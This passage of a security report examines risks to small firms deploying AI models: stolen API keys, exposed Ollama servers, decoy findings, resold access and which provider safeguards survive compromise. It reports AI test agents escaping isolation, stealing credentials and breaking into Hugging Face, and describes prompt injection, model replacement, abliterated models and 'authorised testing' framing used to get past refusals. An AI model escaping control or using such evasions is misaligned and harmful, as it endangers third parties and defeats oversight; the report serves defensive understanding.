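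There is good evidence that advice is not enough. About half the developers of the leaking applications had followed the common advice to forbid disclosure, but their applications leaked anyway. Cline received specific, correct and free advice from an expert and did not act on it for 39 days. When it later tried to follow the standard advice to replace exposed credentials, it deleted the wrong one. Cline now uses short-lived credentials, a ready-made component that removes the step it got wrong. If it had been using them in February, the intruder could not have used an old token eight days after the company fixed the vulnerability.

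But the evidence that components are enough is weak. All 1,200 applications in the study by Yang and colleagues ran on ready-made platforms, and most of those platforms leaked as freely as the others. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues broke into was a ready-made tool for building agents, and everyone who built on it shared its weak sandbox. OpenClaw has many defences, but its rules overlap in such complicated ways that, in their view, users may weaken the protections by mistake.

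Cline's own agent ran on a ready-made component, Anthropic's software for using Claude in GitHub jobs. Cline had to change a setting to let people without editing rights trigger it, which implies that the component blocks them by default. Cline overrode this safe default because it wanted an agent that answered the public. A better component would have offered a safe way to do that, for instance by removing shell access whenever strangers could start the job.

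No study has compared components with advice in small firms, so the claim is plausible but untested. Components seem clearly better for work that is the same everywhere, such as isolating an agent's machine or issuing short-lived tokens. A supplier can do that work once for thousands of customers, and a firm of eight would do it badly. Firms still need advice for decisions that depend on their business. No supplier can know whether the booking assistant should be able to cancel appointments or only propose cancellations for the receptionist to confirm.

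GitHub's ready-made private reporting feature delivered Khan's report to Cline on 1 January, but someone also has to act on such warnings. A company of eight people can't staff a security desk, but it can make one named person responsible for reading these reports, with a second to cover holidays.

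## Self-hosted models, 2026: open servers and missing monitoring

Cline's agent used Claude on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could see the requests and could have suspended the account. If the dental booking firm runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, no model provider can do either.

Self-hosting removes the danger of a stolen model key. The firm pays the same rent whether the model is busy or idle, so an intruder can slow the booking assistant down but can't run up a bill like METR's $600,000. But the firm also loses a warning, because a jump in the bill can be the first sign of a theft.

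*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (the research team of the security company SentinelOne) and the internet-scanning company Censys, points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot watch for abuse or close accounts because it never sees most of the systems that use its weights. The developer also cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### How a private server becomes public

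Most of the evidence on exposed servers concerns Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that a new installation accepts requests only from its own machine. It requires no login, which is reasonable while nobody else can reach it. But changing one setting can open it to the internet, and then anyone who finds the server can use its models or add new ones.

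Some owners could open a server without realising it. Ollama can run in Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs, and Ollama's example command makes the server reachable from other machines. A common Linux firewall tool, ufw, doesn't block this because Docker routes the traffic around it. A small firm could follow the official instructions, turn on ufw and reasonably believe the server was private.

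### How many servers are open

Published counts of Ollama servers range from about 1,000 to 175,000. Cisco's Talos security team made the lowest count, and insecurestack repeated Talos's search seven months later in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. Other counts come from Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). Cornelißen summarises the newest, a scan by the security company Rapid7.

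| When | Who counted | Servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cisco Talos | 1,139 | Servers listed by the search engine Shodan |
| September 2025 | Censys | 10,600 | Public servers, of which 1,500 answered a test prompt |
| Over 293 days | SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once |
| February 2026 | LeakIX | About 12,000 | Servers that required no login |
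| April 2026 | insecurestack | Over 25,000 | The same Shodan search as Talos |
| 10 November 2026 | Rapid7 | 7,675 | Open servers whose model lists Rapid7 examined |

The largest figure is a running total, so it greatly overstates how many servers were open at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the servers only once. About 23,000 kept reappearing and accounted for most of the observations.

The available counts used methods too different to show whether the number of open servers is rising. insecurestack points to a 22-fold increase between the two Shodan searches and argues that better indexing can't explain all of it. But Censys found nine times as many servers as Talos's Shodan search did in the same month, so Shodan must have been missing most of them. The April Shodan count is less than two and a half times Censys's figure, and Rapid7's November count is lower than both.

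It is also unclear how many of the servers belong to small firms. LeakIX argues that the servers it found are not hobbyists' home machines, but the four largest hosting networks it names account for only about a third of them. SentinelLABS attributes 32% of the servers it found to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and home networks. Even when a server is rented from a hosting company, the customer could be a start-up, a student or a bank.

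Counts of AI software in general are much higher. Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI products in July 2026, up from about 164,000 nine months earlier (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Nearly 114,000 of them ran n8n, a program for automating work across applications, and about 77,000 of those ran a version with a recently disclosed critical flaw. Many of the 268,000 systems may require a login, and the count does not show that an attacker could get into them.

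In a smaller survey that did check for logins, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a standard web login in front of them (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Mysterium sells a VPN, so it benefits from alarming results, but the figure is consistent with Ollama's lack of a login.

### What strangers do on an open server

Rapid7 found signs of outsiders on 4,209 (55%) of the 7,675 servers it studied. Adding a model to an Ollama server creates an entry in the server's public list of models. On 3,091 servers, this list contained markers that outsiders had apparently left while testing whether the server accepted commands. Some markers from June remained in November, so the owners had either not noticed them or not cared.

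Other entries were named after closed models such as GPT-4o, which nobody can download, so they were probably small open models that someone had renamed. Renaming would let a reseller charge customers for a better model than they receive, as some transfer stations do.

Entries on 55 servers contained the locations of password files and other secrets that the intruders were trying to get. The entries don't show whether the intruders succeeded.

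A self-hosted server may still be linked to an account with a model provider. Rapid7 found that about 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger might have been able to use that account through the server. Rapid7 did not send requests to the models, so it could not tell how many owners had signed in.

Decoy servers give a better idea of what visitors try to do. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that Matt Lenhard and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Vectoral set up in late October. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours.

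Only about 6% of the addresses were used to generate anything with a model, and about three-quarters of the requests checked what was on the server. Many of the visitors who used a model gave it a riddle about sheep, changing the numbers each time so that a decoy couldn't return a stored answer. Large request counts therefore overstate misuse, at least on decoys that visitors may have recognised.

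A few visitors tried to replace the model, which worries Lenhard because whoever controls a model's answers can also change its tool requests. Suppose an intruder replaced the booking firm's model with one of the same name. The firm's code would send each patient's message to the intruder's model and then carry out the actions it requested. The intruder could cancel appointments without seeing the firm's OAuth tokens, because the firm's server would use them. Limiting each request to the logged-in patient's records would still help, but the intruder could attack every patient who sent a message.

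This is a clearer danger than one SentinelLABS emphasises. SentinelLABS found that 48% of servers advertised support for tools, and it treats these servers as able to take actions. But a model server normally only requests a tool call, which a separate application runs. A stranger who can only send prompts to the booking firm's server therefore can't open the firm's calendars. To do that, the stranger would have to replace the model or reach the application that runs the tools.

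### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, also ran decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) connects much of this activity to silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%.

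They describe automated scanners that looked for exposed servers, computers linked to silver.inc that tested the servers and the quality of their answers, and the marketplace that then sold access through the messaging services Discord and Telegram. Tests usually began two to eight hours after public scanning activity, which suggests that the operators watched published scan results or ran scanners of their own.

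The 35,000 sessions also included a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. By late January, that campaign made up 60% of the traffic. An open MCP server may let a stranger use the tools directly, so it can be much more dangerous than an open model server.

The decoys also could not show how many real servers silver.inc used. Cohen and Fogel have direct evidence of the tests, but the resale of any particular victim's server is an inference from the links between the testers and the shop. A customer paying for a leading closed model would have little use for a small open one. A victim's server would be more useful to the shop if it was a gateway holding paid keys, or if the shop was willing to deceive its customers.

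The targets included customer-support chatbots that required no login and had no limit on requests. The booking firm could therefore attract the same attackers even if it used a hosted model.

### An attack tool on a borrowed model

On 12 June 2026 the security company Sysdig watched someone connect an automated hacking tool to an open Ollama server. The tool identified a target's software, looked for known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and searched captured files for passwords. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that a model made the decisions at each stage. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the tool reconnected two days later.

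The tool sent its instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read most of its design and watch the developer add some stages and rewrite others during the day. The agents that later reached Amazon's decoys also sent their instructions with every request.

Sysdig saw no real victim. All the targets were on private networks, including practice applications the developer had apparently built and a range of addresses used by the training site Hack The Box. Clark acknowledges that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, although using someone else's server without permission is still illegal. The case is good evidence that people use open servers to develop attack tools, but it doesn't show that this tool had broken into anything.

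The borrowed server probably gave the developer little extra ability. Three of the models the tool requested had between 4 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on many laptops. Privacy may have been the more important advantage. The tool sent well over a hundred requests to extract passwords and other secrets from files. A hosted provider might have noticed this pattern and traced it to an account, but the developer had no account on the open server. Clark points out that an owner who has left a server open is probably not watching it, and would see only that the machine was busier.

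### OpenAI's escaped agents and a Modal customer

In July 2026, AI agents used another organisation's open server in a real intrusion. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off, when they escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find solutions to the test.

On the way, the agents took over an application hosted by Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The application was connected with CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity exercises, and was not a model server. Modal says its customer had designed the application to run code from anyone on the internet and had put it online without a login. The agents gained full control of the customer's container, the isolated space where the application ran.

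OpenAI reports that the agents used the container to relay traffic, contact other services with exposed credentials and share data with other agents. The timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) describes the container as their base for the whole campaign. The agents also connected it to Hugging Face's private network using credentials they had stolen there, which helped them get around further protections.

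Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had not compromised Modal's platform. Modal also says that no other customer's work was affected and that applications require a login by default. The customer had overridden a safe default, much as Cline did when it let strangers start its issue agent.

The customer made a mistake, but closing that one application might not have protected Hugging Face. The agents also used exposed accounts on other services, and they could have looked for another open server. As in the 1,000-firm example, they needed only one suitable machine, which could have belonged to any firm. OpenAI had far more control over the outcome because it ran the agents and was responsible for keeping them isolated.

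None of these accounts names the customer, which could have been a small firm, a university group or a large company. Most of the known harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how the customer configured its application. Hugging Face did recover some of the agents' logs from the open container and used them to reconstruct the attack.

### Safeguards in the weights

Research from 2025 and 2026 generally finds that a fairly short round of fine-tuning can undo much of a downloaded model's refusal training. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals, so the booking firm would need to retest its model after training it on old patient conversations.

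People also share models that have already been altered. Sysdig's tool first requested an "abliterated" Llama model, one whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals. The tool's instructions also repeatedly described its work as authorised security testing, apparently so that ordinary models wouldn't refuse.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data appears to protect a model for longer than refusals alone, because later training has less knowledge to bring back. But it can't stop someone from supplying the missing information in a prompt, and it is hard to apply to general programming skills that both attackers and defenders need.

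Resistance to prompt injection varies widely among small open models, even those of similar size. Researchers use different attacks and tasks, so a model that does well in one test may do badly in another. A small firm therefore can't assume that a new or popular open model will match the results that OpenAI and Anthropic report for their leading models. It has to test the exact model it runs and limit what an injected instruction could do.

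Keeping a model closed protects outsiders only while open models lag behind it. If, for illustration, open models were seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, one would have matched the April abilities of Claude Mythos Preview by about November. Once criminals can download a comparable model, they can run it without a stolen key or a contractor's access.

Most of the exposed servers run models much less capable than the best open ones. The most common models in SentinelLABS's data had 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the formats it saw were heavily compressed to run on cheaper hardware. A criminal who wants the best open model has to find an unusually powerful server or rent one.

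### When stolen weights matter

If the booking firm runs an unmodified public model, a thief who copies the weights gets only what is already available for free. The firm should focus on protecting its patients' data, its tokens and access to the machine.

LeakIX found servers holding private fine-tuned models that had taken months to train, and a stranger could copy the weights from some of those servers. A competitor could use a copy to benefit from the firm's work. The copy might also reveal patient information, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The firm can't take back a copied model. Fireworks' customers had to consider the same risk when intruders reached their "incomplete models".

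An attacker with an exact copy of the firm's model could also test injected messages without the firm noticing, much as Khan tested his attack on his own copy of Cline's project. If the firm uses an unmodified public model, an attacker who works out which one can do the same. Keeping fine-tuned weights private therefore helps a little against prompt injection, but it can't replace limits on the model's tools.

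A stolen model would matter more to outsiders if its owner had trained it for a dangerous task, such as finding flaws in software. Few small firms are likely to have such a model, but a company that sells automated security testing might, and the weights could be the most dangerous thing it owns.

### The case for self-hosting

Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion is one of the strongest arguments for self-hosting. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. By self-hosting, Hugging Face also avoided sending the attack records, and the credentials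 they mentioned, to a model provider.

The lack of provider safeguards helped the defender in this case. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model for such work before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Few small deployers could do the same. Hugging Face is an AI company with suitable hardware and staff who know how to use it. In the comments on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for companies without such equipment. Another replied that four small machines could run GLM 5.2, but neither gave test results. An eight-person firm would probably do better to decide in advance which incident-response company to call.

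Privacy is a more practical reason for the booking firm, because patients' messages don't have to go to a model provider or an inference host. The firm also controls when the model changes, and no provider can withdraw it. ENISA, by contrast, lost access to Mythos Preview after a US export order.

The privacy advantage of self-hosting depends on keeping strangers off the server. Rapid7 found that 28% of the open servers also held embedding models, which software often uses to search documents, and suspects that many of those servers were connected to internal files. Cornelißen warns that versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 have a flaw that can expose the contents of a server's memory, which for the booking firm might include patients' recent messages.

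Patients only need to reach the booking application, so the firm can keep the model server on a private connection. Cornelißen recommends testing whether the server can be reached from another network, such as a mobile phone's. He also suggests comparing its model list with what the team installed, although a clean list doesn't rule out an intrusion because an intruder can delete entries. If an unexplained model appears, the firm should disconnect the server, save the evidence, replace any credentials the server held and rebuild it, rather than just delete the model.

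## Which upstream safeguards still work when the deployer is compromised

A firm that self-hosts a model loses every upstream safeguard except the refusals trained into the weights. A firm that uses a hosted model keeps the provider's other safeguards too, but if an intruder gets its API key, the intruder's requests look to the provider like the customer's.

A safeguard transfers if it keeps working after the deployer's security has failed. Whether it does depends largely on what it examines. Refusals and classifiers respond to the content of a request, so they should treat a thief like anyone else. An identity check verifies who opened the account, so anyone with that account's key can use the access the check granted. The table compares the safeguards after four kinds of event. It covers only misuse of the model, because no provider can recover patient records that have already leaked.

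| Safeguard | Stolen key | Prompt injection | Breached intermediary | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works | Works only if the injected request is itself forbidden | Works against stolen keys, but not if the intruder alters answers | Works until someone trains it away |
| Input and output classifiers | Work unless the account is exempt | Help if they screen for injection | Same as refusal training | Absent unless the firm adds its own |
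| Account monitoring and bans | May notice a change in use, but a ban hits the victim | Seldom notice | May see only the intermediary's account | Absent |
| Identity checks and special access | Fail, and may help the thief | No effect | Fail | Absent |
| Regional limits | Easy to evade | No effect | Easy to evade | Absent |
| Restricting a key to certain internet addresses | Works unless the thief uses the firm's server | No effect | Works unless the intruder uses the intermediary's servers | A firewall can do the same job |
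| Short-lived credentials | Make a copied token useless once it expires | Reduce the value of a leaked token | Work only once the intruder is out | No model key to protect |
| Spending caps | Limit the bill | Limit the bill | Limit the bill | No usage bill |
| Detection of leaked keys | Works if the key appears in public | No effect | Seldom works | No model key to protect |

### Refusals and classifiers

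OpenAI described its version of these safeguards in September 2026, while preparing to release GPT-6 Astra. It had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers of protection against misuse: the model refuses some requests, classifiers screen the traffic, and OpenAI looks for abuse afterwards, which it calls offline detection.

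In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers may stop some of the requests that Astra didn't refuse, but OpenAI chose the tests, and a determined attacker can invent new jailbreaks.

These safeguards don't depend on whose key is in use. A thief who stole the dental booking firm's key and asked for help breaking into a hospital should get the same refusals as a paying customer. Accounts with special settings are the exception, because anyone who steals one of their keys also gets its exemption from safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers did not block cyber requests to Mythos Preview, and METR holds some keys to models without production safeguards.

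Content safeguards help much less against prompt injection, because injected instructions often break no content rule, and even the best models still follow some of them. OpenAI also runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stop it. It built them to catch a model misbehaving on its own, as its agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. They might also stop an agent that has followed an injected instruction, if the resulting action looks unauthorised. Cancelling an appointment may not look unauthorised, because it is part of the booking assistant's job.

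The provider screens an answer before sending it, so it also can't see what an intruder at a breached gateway changes afterward. The intruder could add a tool request that the model never made, and the booking firm's code might carry it out.

Safeguards on a closed model matter less once open models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

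Researchers have studied model behaviour far more than billing and accounts. Of the 120 studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 44.2% focused on whether models follow their policies. Only 13.3% covered cost and availability, accountability, or whether customers get the model they pay for. The evidence for the remaining safeguards therefore comes mostly from providers' documents and customers' complaints.

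### Accounts that vouch for the thief

A provider can use what it knows about a customer to decide which requests to allow. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue due to get them next.

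A stolen key undermines both arrangements. A new account that immediately asks about exploits might soon face the stricter refusals. But if the booking firm's account has two years of harmless appointment traffic, it presumably starts with a good rating, and a thief using it may get further before OpenAI reacts. If the victim belonged to Daybreak Blue, the thief could get abilities that OpenAI withholds from ordinary customers, so passing the identity check makes an account more valuable to steal.

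Billing departments can make the same mistake about identity. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a post on Google's forum by a developer using the name zanbezi, describes more than €54,000 in charges for automated Gemini requests that did not match the activity of the users of the developer's firm. Google's support staff classified the charges as valid usage because the requests had come from the firm's own project, and they refused to adjust the bill.

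Monitoring can partly make up for this, and it may work better for a small firm than for a large one. A thief went unnoticed at METR for three weeks because its experiments made usage irregular, but a booking assistant that starts writing software in the middle of the night is easy to spot. A provider could compare each account's traffic with its past traffic, or with the purpose the customer declared at signup. Okta reports that some providers already detect stolen accounts, log the users out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

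Banning the account protects outsiders from misuse through it, but it also shuts down the customer's booking assistant, and the thief may have other stolen keys to use. Suspending only the stolen key and telling the customer would usually do less harm, provided the thief doesn't control the whole account.

### Where the request comes from

Regional limits are meant to keep customers in certain countries from using a model. They work poorly against stolen accounts, which usually belong to someone in a permitted country. The thief's own location might still reveal the theft, but Okta describes browsers built for using stolen logins that let the thief avoid location checks by routing traffic through another computer.

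Restricting a key to particular internet addresses is a much stronger safeguard. Google lets customers list the addresses a Gemini key will work from, and OpenAI has a similar setting. If the booking firm's key works only from its own server, a reseller who copies the key can't use it elsewhere. At METR, this would have forced the thief to send three weeks of traffic through the researcher's server, where someone might have noticed it.

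The customer has to set up an IP allowlist, and a firm on a hosting platform whose addresses keep changing may not be able to. An allowlist also does not stop an intruder who sends requests from the permitted server.

### Credentials that expire

Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers replace permanent API keys with workload identity federation, which uses an identity the customer's program already has, for example with its cloud company. The cloud company gives the program a signed statement identifying it. The program sends the statement to the model provider, which checks the signed statement against rules the customer has set and returns a temporary token.

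Under Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the token can last from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, and the guided set-up suggests ten minutes. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes much the same process and adds that the customer can narrow a token's permissions. OpenAI issues no refresh token, so the program must prove its identity again to get a new one.

A copied token is then of little use. The LiteLLM malware would have collected tokens that expired the same day, and nobody could have used a forgotten key 136 days later. But an intruder who controls the program can keep requesting new tokens, as with Vercel's short-lived tokens. Anthropic also warns that the method is only as secure as the service that confirms the program's identity.

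Anthropic's software looks for an ordinary API key first and uses it if it finds one, so a firm that switches to the new tokens but leaves the old key on the server could easily keep using that key without noticing. Even if the program did use the new tokens, a thief could still use the old key until someone deleted it. This danger is realistic, because Cline and LiteLLM both left exposed credentials working after they meant to revoke them.

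An eight-person firm that rents its server from a large cloud company already has most of what it needs, and the guided set-up removes some of the work. But a program running on a laptop may have no suitable identity to use. Some firms would also have to pay more, because the gateway company OpenRouter offers such credentials only on its Business and Enterprise plans, according to its *Workload identity federation*.

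### How Google Maps keys came to work for Gemini

Sometimes the provider's own instructions lead to a key being exposed. For years Google told developers to paste their Google Maps key into their web pages, where any visitor could read it. This did little harm while the key mainly identified which project to bill. But Google used the same type of key for Gemini, where it gave access to paid models and stored files. According to Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, a Gemini key "is actually a standard Google API key behind the scenes".

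When a company with a public Maps key turned on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project, the key also began to work for Gemini unless someone had restricted it. Google sent no warning. New keys were unrestricted by default, so developers who never changed that setting were exposed.

Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reports that Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys exposed in this way. The archive doesn't contain the whole web, so there were probably more. The keys were live, but that doesn't mean anyone had misused them.

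The owners of the keys included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. It would be unreasonable to expect an eight-person firm to spot a problem that Google's engineers had missed. This is among the clearest cases in which a deployer's small size did not cause the problem.

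Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified it as a bug on 2 December, and by 12 December it had begun to block exposed keys from Gemini. But the default stayed in place until 19 June 2026, almost seven months after the report, when Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys.

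Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) describes the larger change, a new type of key that works only for Gemini by default. Google planned to reject the older type completely by September. That would prevent a key created for a map from gaining access to a model.

### Two bills, one clear link

The bill that attracted the most attention went to a start-up that normally spent $180 a month. Its owner said that someone had stolen a Google Cloud key and run up $82,314.44 in charges between 11 and 12 February 2026, about 38 years of the company's usual spending (The Hacker News, 2026). 3DTested's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes the victim as a Mexican software firm with three developers.

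Truffle Security lists this case among the consequences it heard about after its disclosure, but the link to the Maps flaw is unproven. The Hacker News wrote at the time that nobody knew whether anyone had exploited the flaw. A thief could have taken the key from the firm's code or from an infected computer. The charges also came before Truffle Security's 90-day deadline for Google to fix the problem, so a thief who used the flaw would probably have had to discover it independently, which is possible since it needed little skill.

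A Brazilian family tyre shop has a much better case. The owner's post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), describes an API key created in 2021 for the map on the shop's website. In late 2025 the owner used AI Studio, Google's tool for building with Gemini, to make a small tyre-classifying program, and accepted a prompt to turn on Gemini. On 10 June 2026 someone used the old Maps key for more than 600,000 Gemini requests. Google charged the shop's card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending.

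This is the owner's account, but it identifies the key and closely matches the flaw. The theft happened nine days before Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys. Google had been blocking long-dormant unrestricted keys since 7 May, but a key still used for a map on a live website might not have counted as dormant.

The shop could have prevented the loss by restricting the key in 2021. But Google had told developers that publishing such keys was safe, and then changed what the keys could do. Most of the responsibility belongs to Google, because only Google knew which existing keys would gain access.

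### Finding keys after they leak

Providers can cancel some leaked keys before the owner notices. GitHub scans public code for Claude keys and reports any it finds to Anthropic, which deactivates them automatically and emails the customer. Google runs a similar system. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, wrote in the forum thread about the €54,000 bill that the system shut down his own key within minutes when he published it by accident.

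Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes an attempt to extend such scanning to the rest of the public internet. By September 2025 the project, started by the security researcher Silas Cutler, had found OpenAI keys 4,700 times, but there were only 103 distinct keys. One exposed key can appear in many places, so the number of sightings greatly overstates the number of careless customers.

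These systems work only if the key appears somewhere the scanner can look. The thieves who robbed METR, LiteLLM's users and Fireworks' customers copied keys from private systems, and a reseller has good reason to keep a working key out of sight. Some stolen keys do surface later, though. Okta found 24 that still worked in the batch of malware data that criminals had given away on Telegram, so a provider watching such channels could have cancelled them.

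Automatic cancellation also has a drawback, since the booking assistant would stop working until someone replaced the key. Amazon sometimes responds to an exposed credential with quarantine policies instead, which are meant to reduce the risk without disrupting the customer's systems. Immediate cancellation seems right for a key that can only call a model, because a firm can recover more easily from an overnight outage than from an $80,000 bill.

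### What a theft costs

Without a cap, the loss from a stolen key is the thief's rate of spending multiplied by the time until someone cuts off the key. A cap limits the loss, though providers take a little while to enforce it. If *r* is the rate, *t* the time, *C* the amount left under the cap and *d* the delay in enforcing it, the loss *L* is

L = min(r · t, C + r · d)

At $100,000 a day, a theft that lasts three hours costs $12,500, and one that lasts three weeks costs $2.1 million. A token that expires after an hour would limit the loss to about $4,200 if the thief could not obtain another.

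Smaller companies can run up charges at that rate too, even though it comes from Mandiant's worst cases. In 13 hours, zanbezi's firm ran up €54,000, or almost exactly €100,000 a day, after merely adding a feature that generated short pieces of web content. At that rate, spending would have passed the firm's €80 budget alert threshold in little more than a minute, but the alert arrived a few hours late. By the time the firm reacted, the bill was about €28,000, and it kept growing because Google's cost reports lagged behind the actual usage.

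A hard spending cap does not need anyone to monitor the account. Google introduced caps for Gemini on 16 March 2026, about a month after the start-up's $82,314 bill, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). Customers can set a cap for each project, and Google also sets one for the whole account. According to Google's *Billing*, the account cap depends on what the customer has paid in the past.

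| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links a billing account | $250 |
| 2 | Has paid $100, and 3 days have passed since its first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | Has paid $1,000, and 30 days have passed since its first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

A thief spending $100,000 a day would reach a $250 cap in less than four minutes. Google's reporting can lag by about ten minutes, which would add around $700, so the firm would lose less than $1,000.

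The account cap protects new customers well but established ones poorly, because payments for any Google Cloud product count towards the tier that sets the cap. A firm that spends $100 a month on hosting would qualify for the highest tier in less than a year, even if it hardly used Gemini. The start-up that usually spent $180 a month would have qualified after six months. Under the present rules, a thief could then run up at least $20,000 in charges on its account. The tyre shop's $14,000 bill came after Google had announced the caps. The bill may have got that high because years of payments had moved the shop into a high tier.

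Google raises a customer's tier automatically, and *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* presents this as an advantage because growing customers get higher limits sooner. OpenAI also raises tiers automatically as a customer's spending increases, according to *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*. For a firm with steady usage, the higher limit only increases how much a thief can spend.

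Prepayment can limit the loss too. New Gemini customers pay in advance by default, and their keys stop working when the credit runs out. Google recommends turning on automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, but the top-ups that keep a firm's booking assistant running also let a thief keep spending the firm's money.

OpenAI leaves more to the customer, who has to turn on a hard spending limit. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the limit resets each month, so a thief who goes unnoticed past the end of the month can spend a second month's allowance.

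Customers also can't assume a control will stay in place. In 2024, OpenAI introduced monthly spending caps that rejected a project's requests once it exceeded its limit. Users in the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* later complained that these caps were gone and that the remaining budget settings no longer stopped traffic. OpenAI's current documentation includes hard limits again. A firm that set a cap two years ago should check that it still blocks requests.

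A spending cap is less disruptive when each project has its own. If the booking firm keeps its experiments and its live assistant in separate OpenAI projects, each with its own limit, a thief who takes the experimental key can use up that project's budget without stopping the assistant. Google's account cap is more disruptive, because reaching it suspends every project on the account until the next month.

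### A serious attack can fit under the cap

A spending cap limits the customer's bill, but a thief may not need to spend much to harm someone else. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was AISI's hardest test of hacking ability so far. The network had stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, but both models broke into it in every run they completed.

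Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50. A $250 monthly cap would therefore cover one typical run, and a $2,000 cap would cover 11.

Such a run would barely show up in the accounts of a firm that spends thousands of dollars a month. The booking firm might notice that its bill had doubled, but by then the attack would be over.

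AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results do not show what a thief could do with an ordinary key. With the safeguards on, the thief would have to get past refusals and classifiers throughout many hours of obviously offensive work. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start.

The test shows why a provider can't rely on spending caps to protect outsiders. Lowering the cap to $50 would make the booking assistant hard to run but would still pay for AISI's fastest run. Only the content safeguards, or someone noticing the thief's activity, could then stop an attack made with a stolen key. An account with relaxed cyber safeguards is therefore much more dangerous to lose, even if its spending limit is low.

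### Cloud resellers and zero data retention

A small firm can buy access to a model from a cloud company instead of from the model's developer, such as Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure. Refusals come with the model either way, but the cloud company handles credentials, billing and much of the monitoring, so what the developer promises on its own website may not apply.

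Spending limits can differ even among one company's services. Google's prepaid credits cover only the Gemini API, and a customer who uses Gemini through the company's Enterprise Agent Platform gets an ordinary cloud bill. The billing caps are not available to customers who pay by invoice. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, complained about the new account cap on Google's forum. A later post in the thread, from a customer who did not use AI Studio, asked whether the cap would still apply. A firm could easily believe its limit covers all its use of the model when it covers only part of it.

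Cloud companies were also slower to accept reports of leaked keys. Consumer Reports found that Google and OpenAI accepted them automatically from KeyDrop, but researchers had to email Amazon or use Microsoft's web portal. However, a program running on the same cloud as the model can often use temporary credentials without extra setup. Buying through a reseller is not clearly safer or riskier, though a thief can do more with a stolen cloud credential than with a stolen model key.

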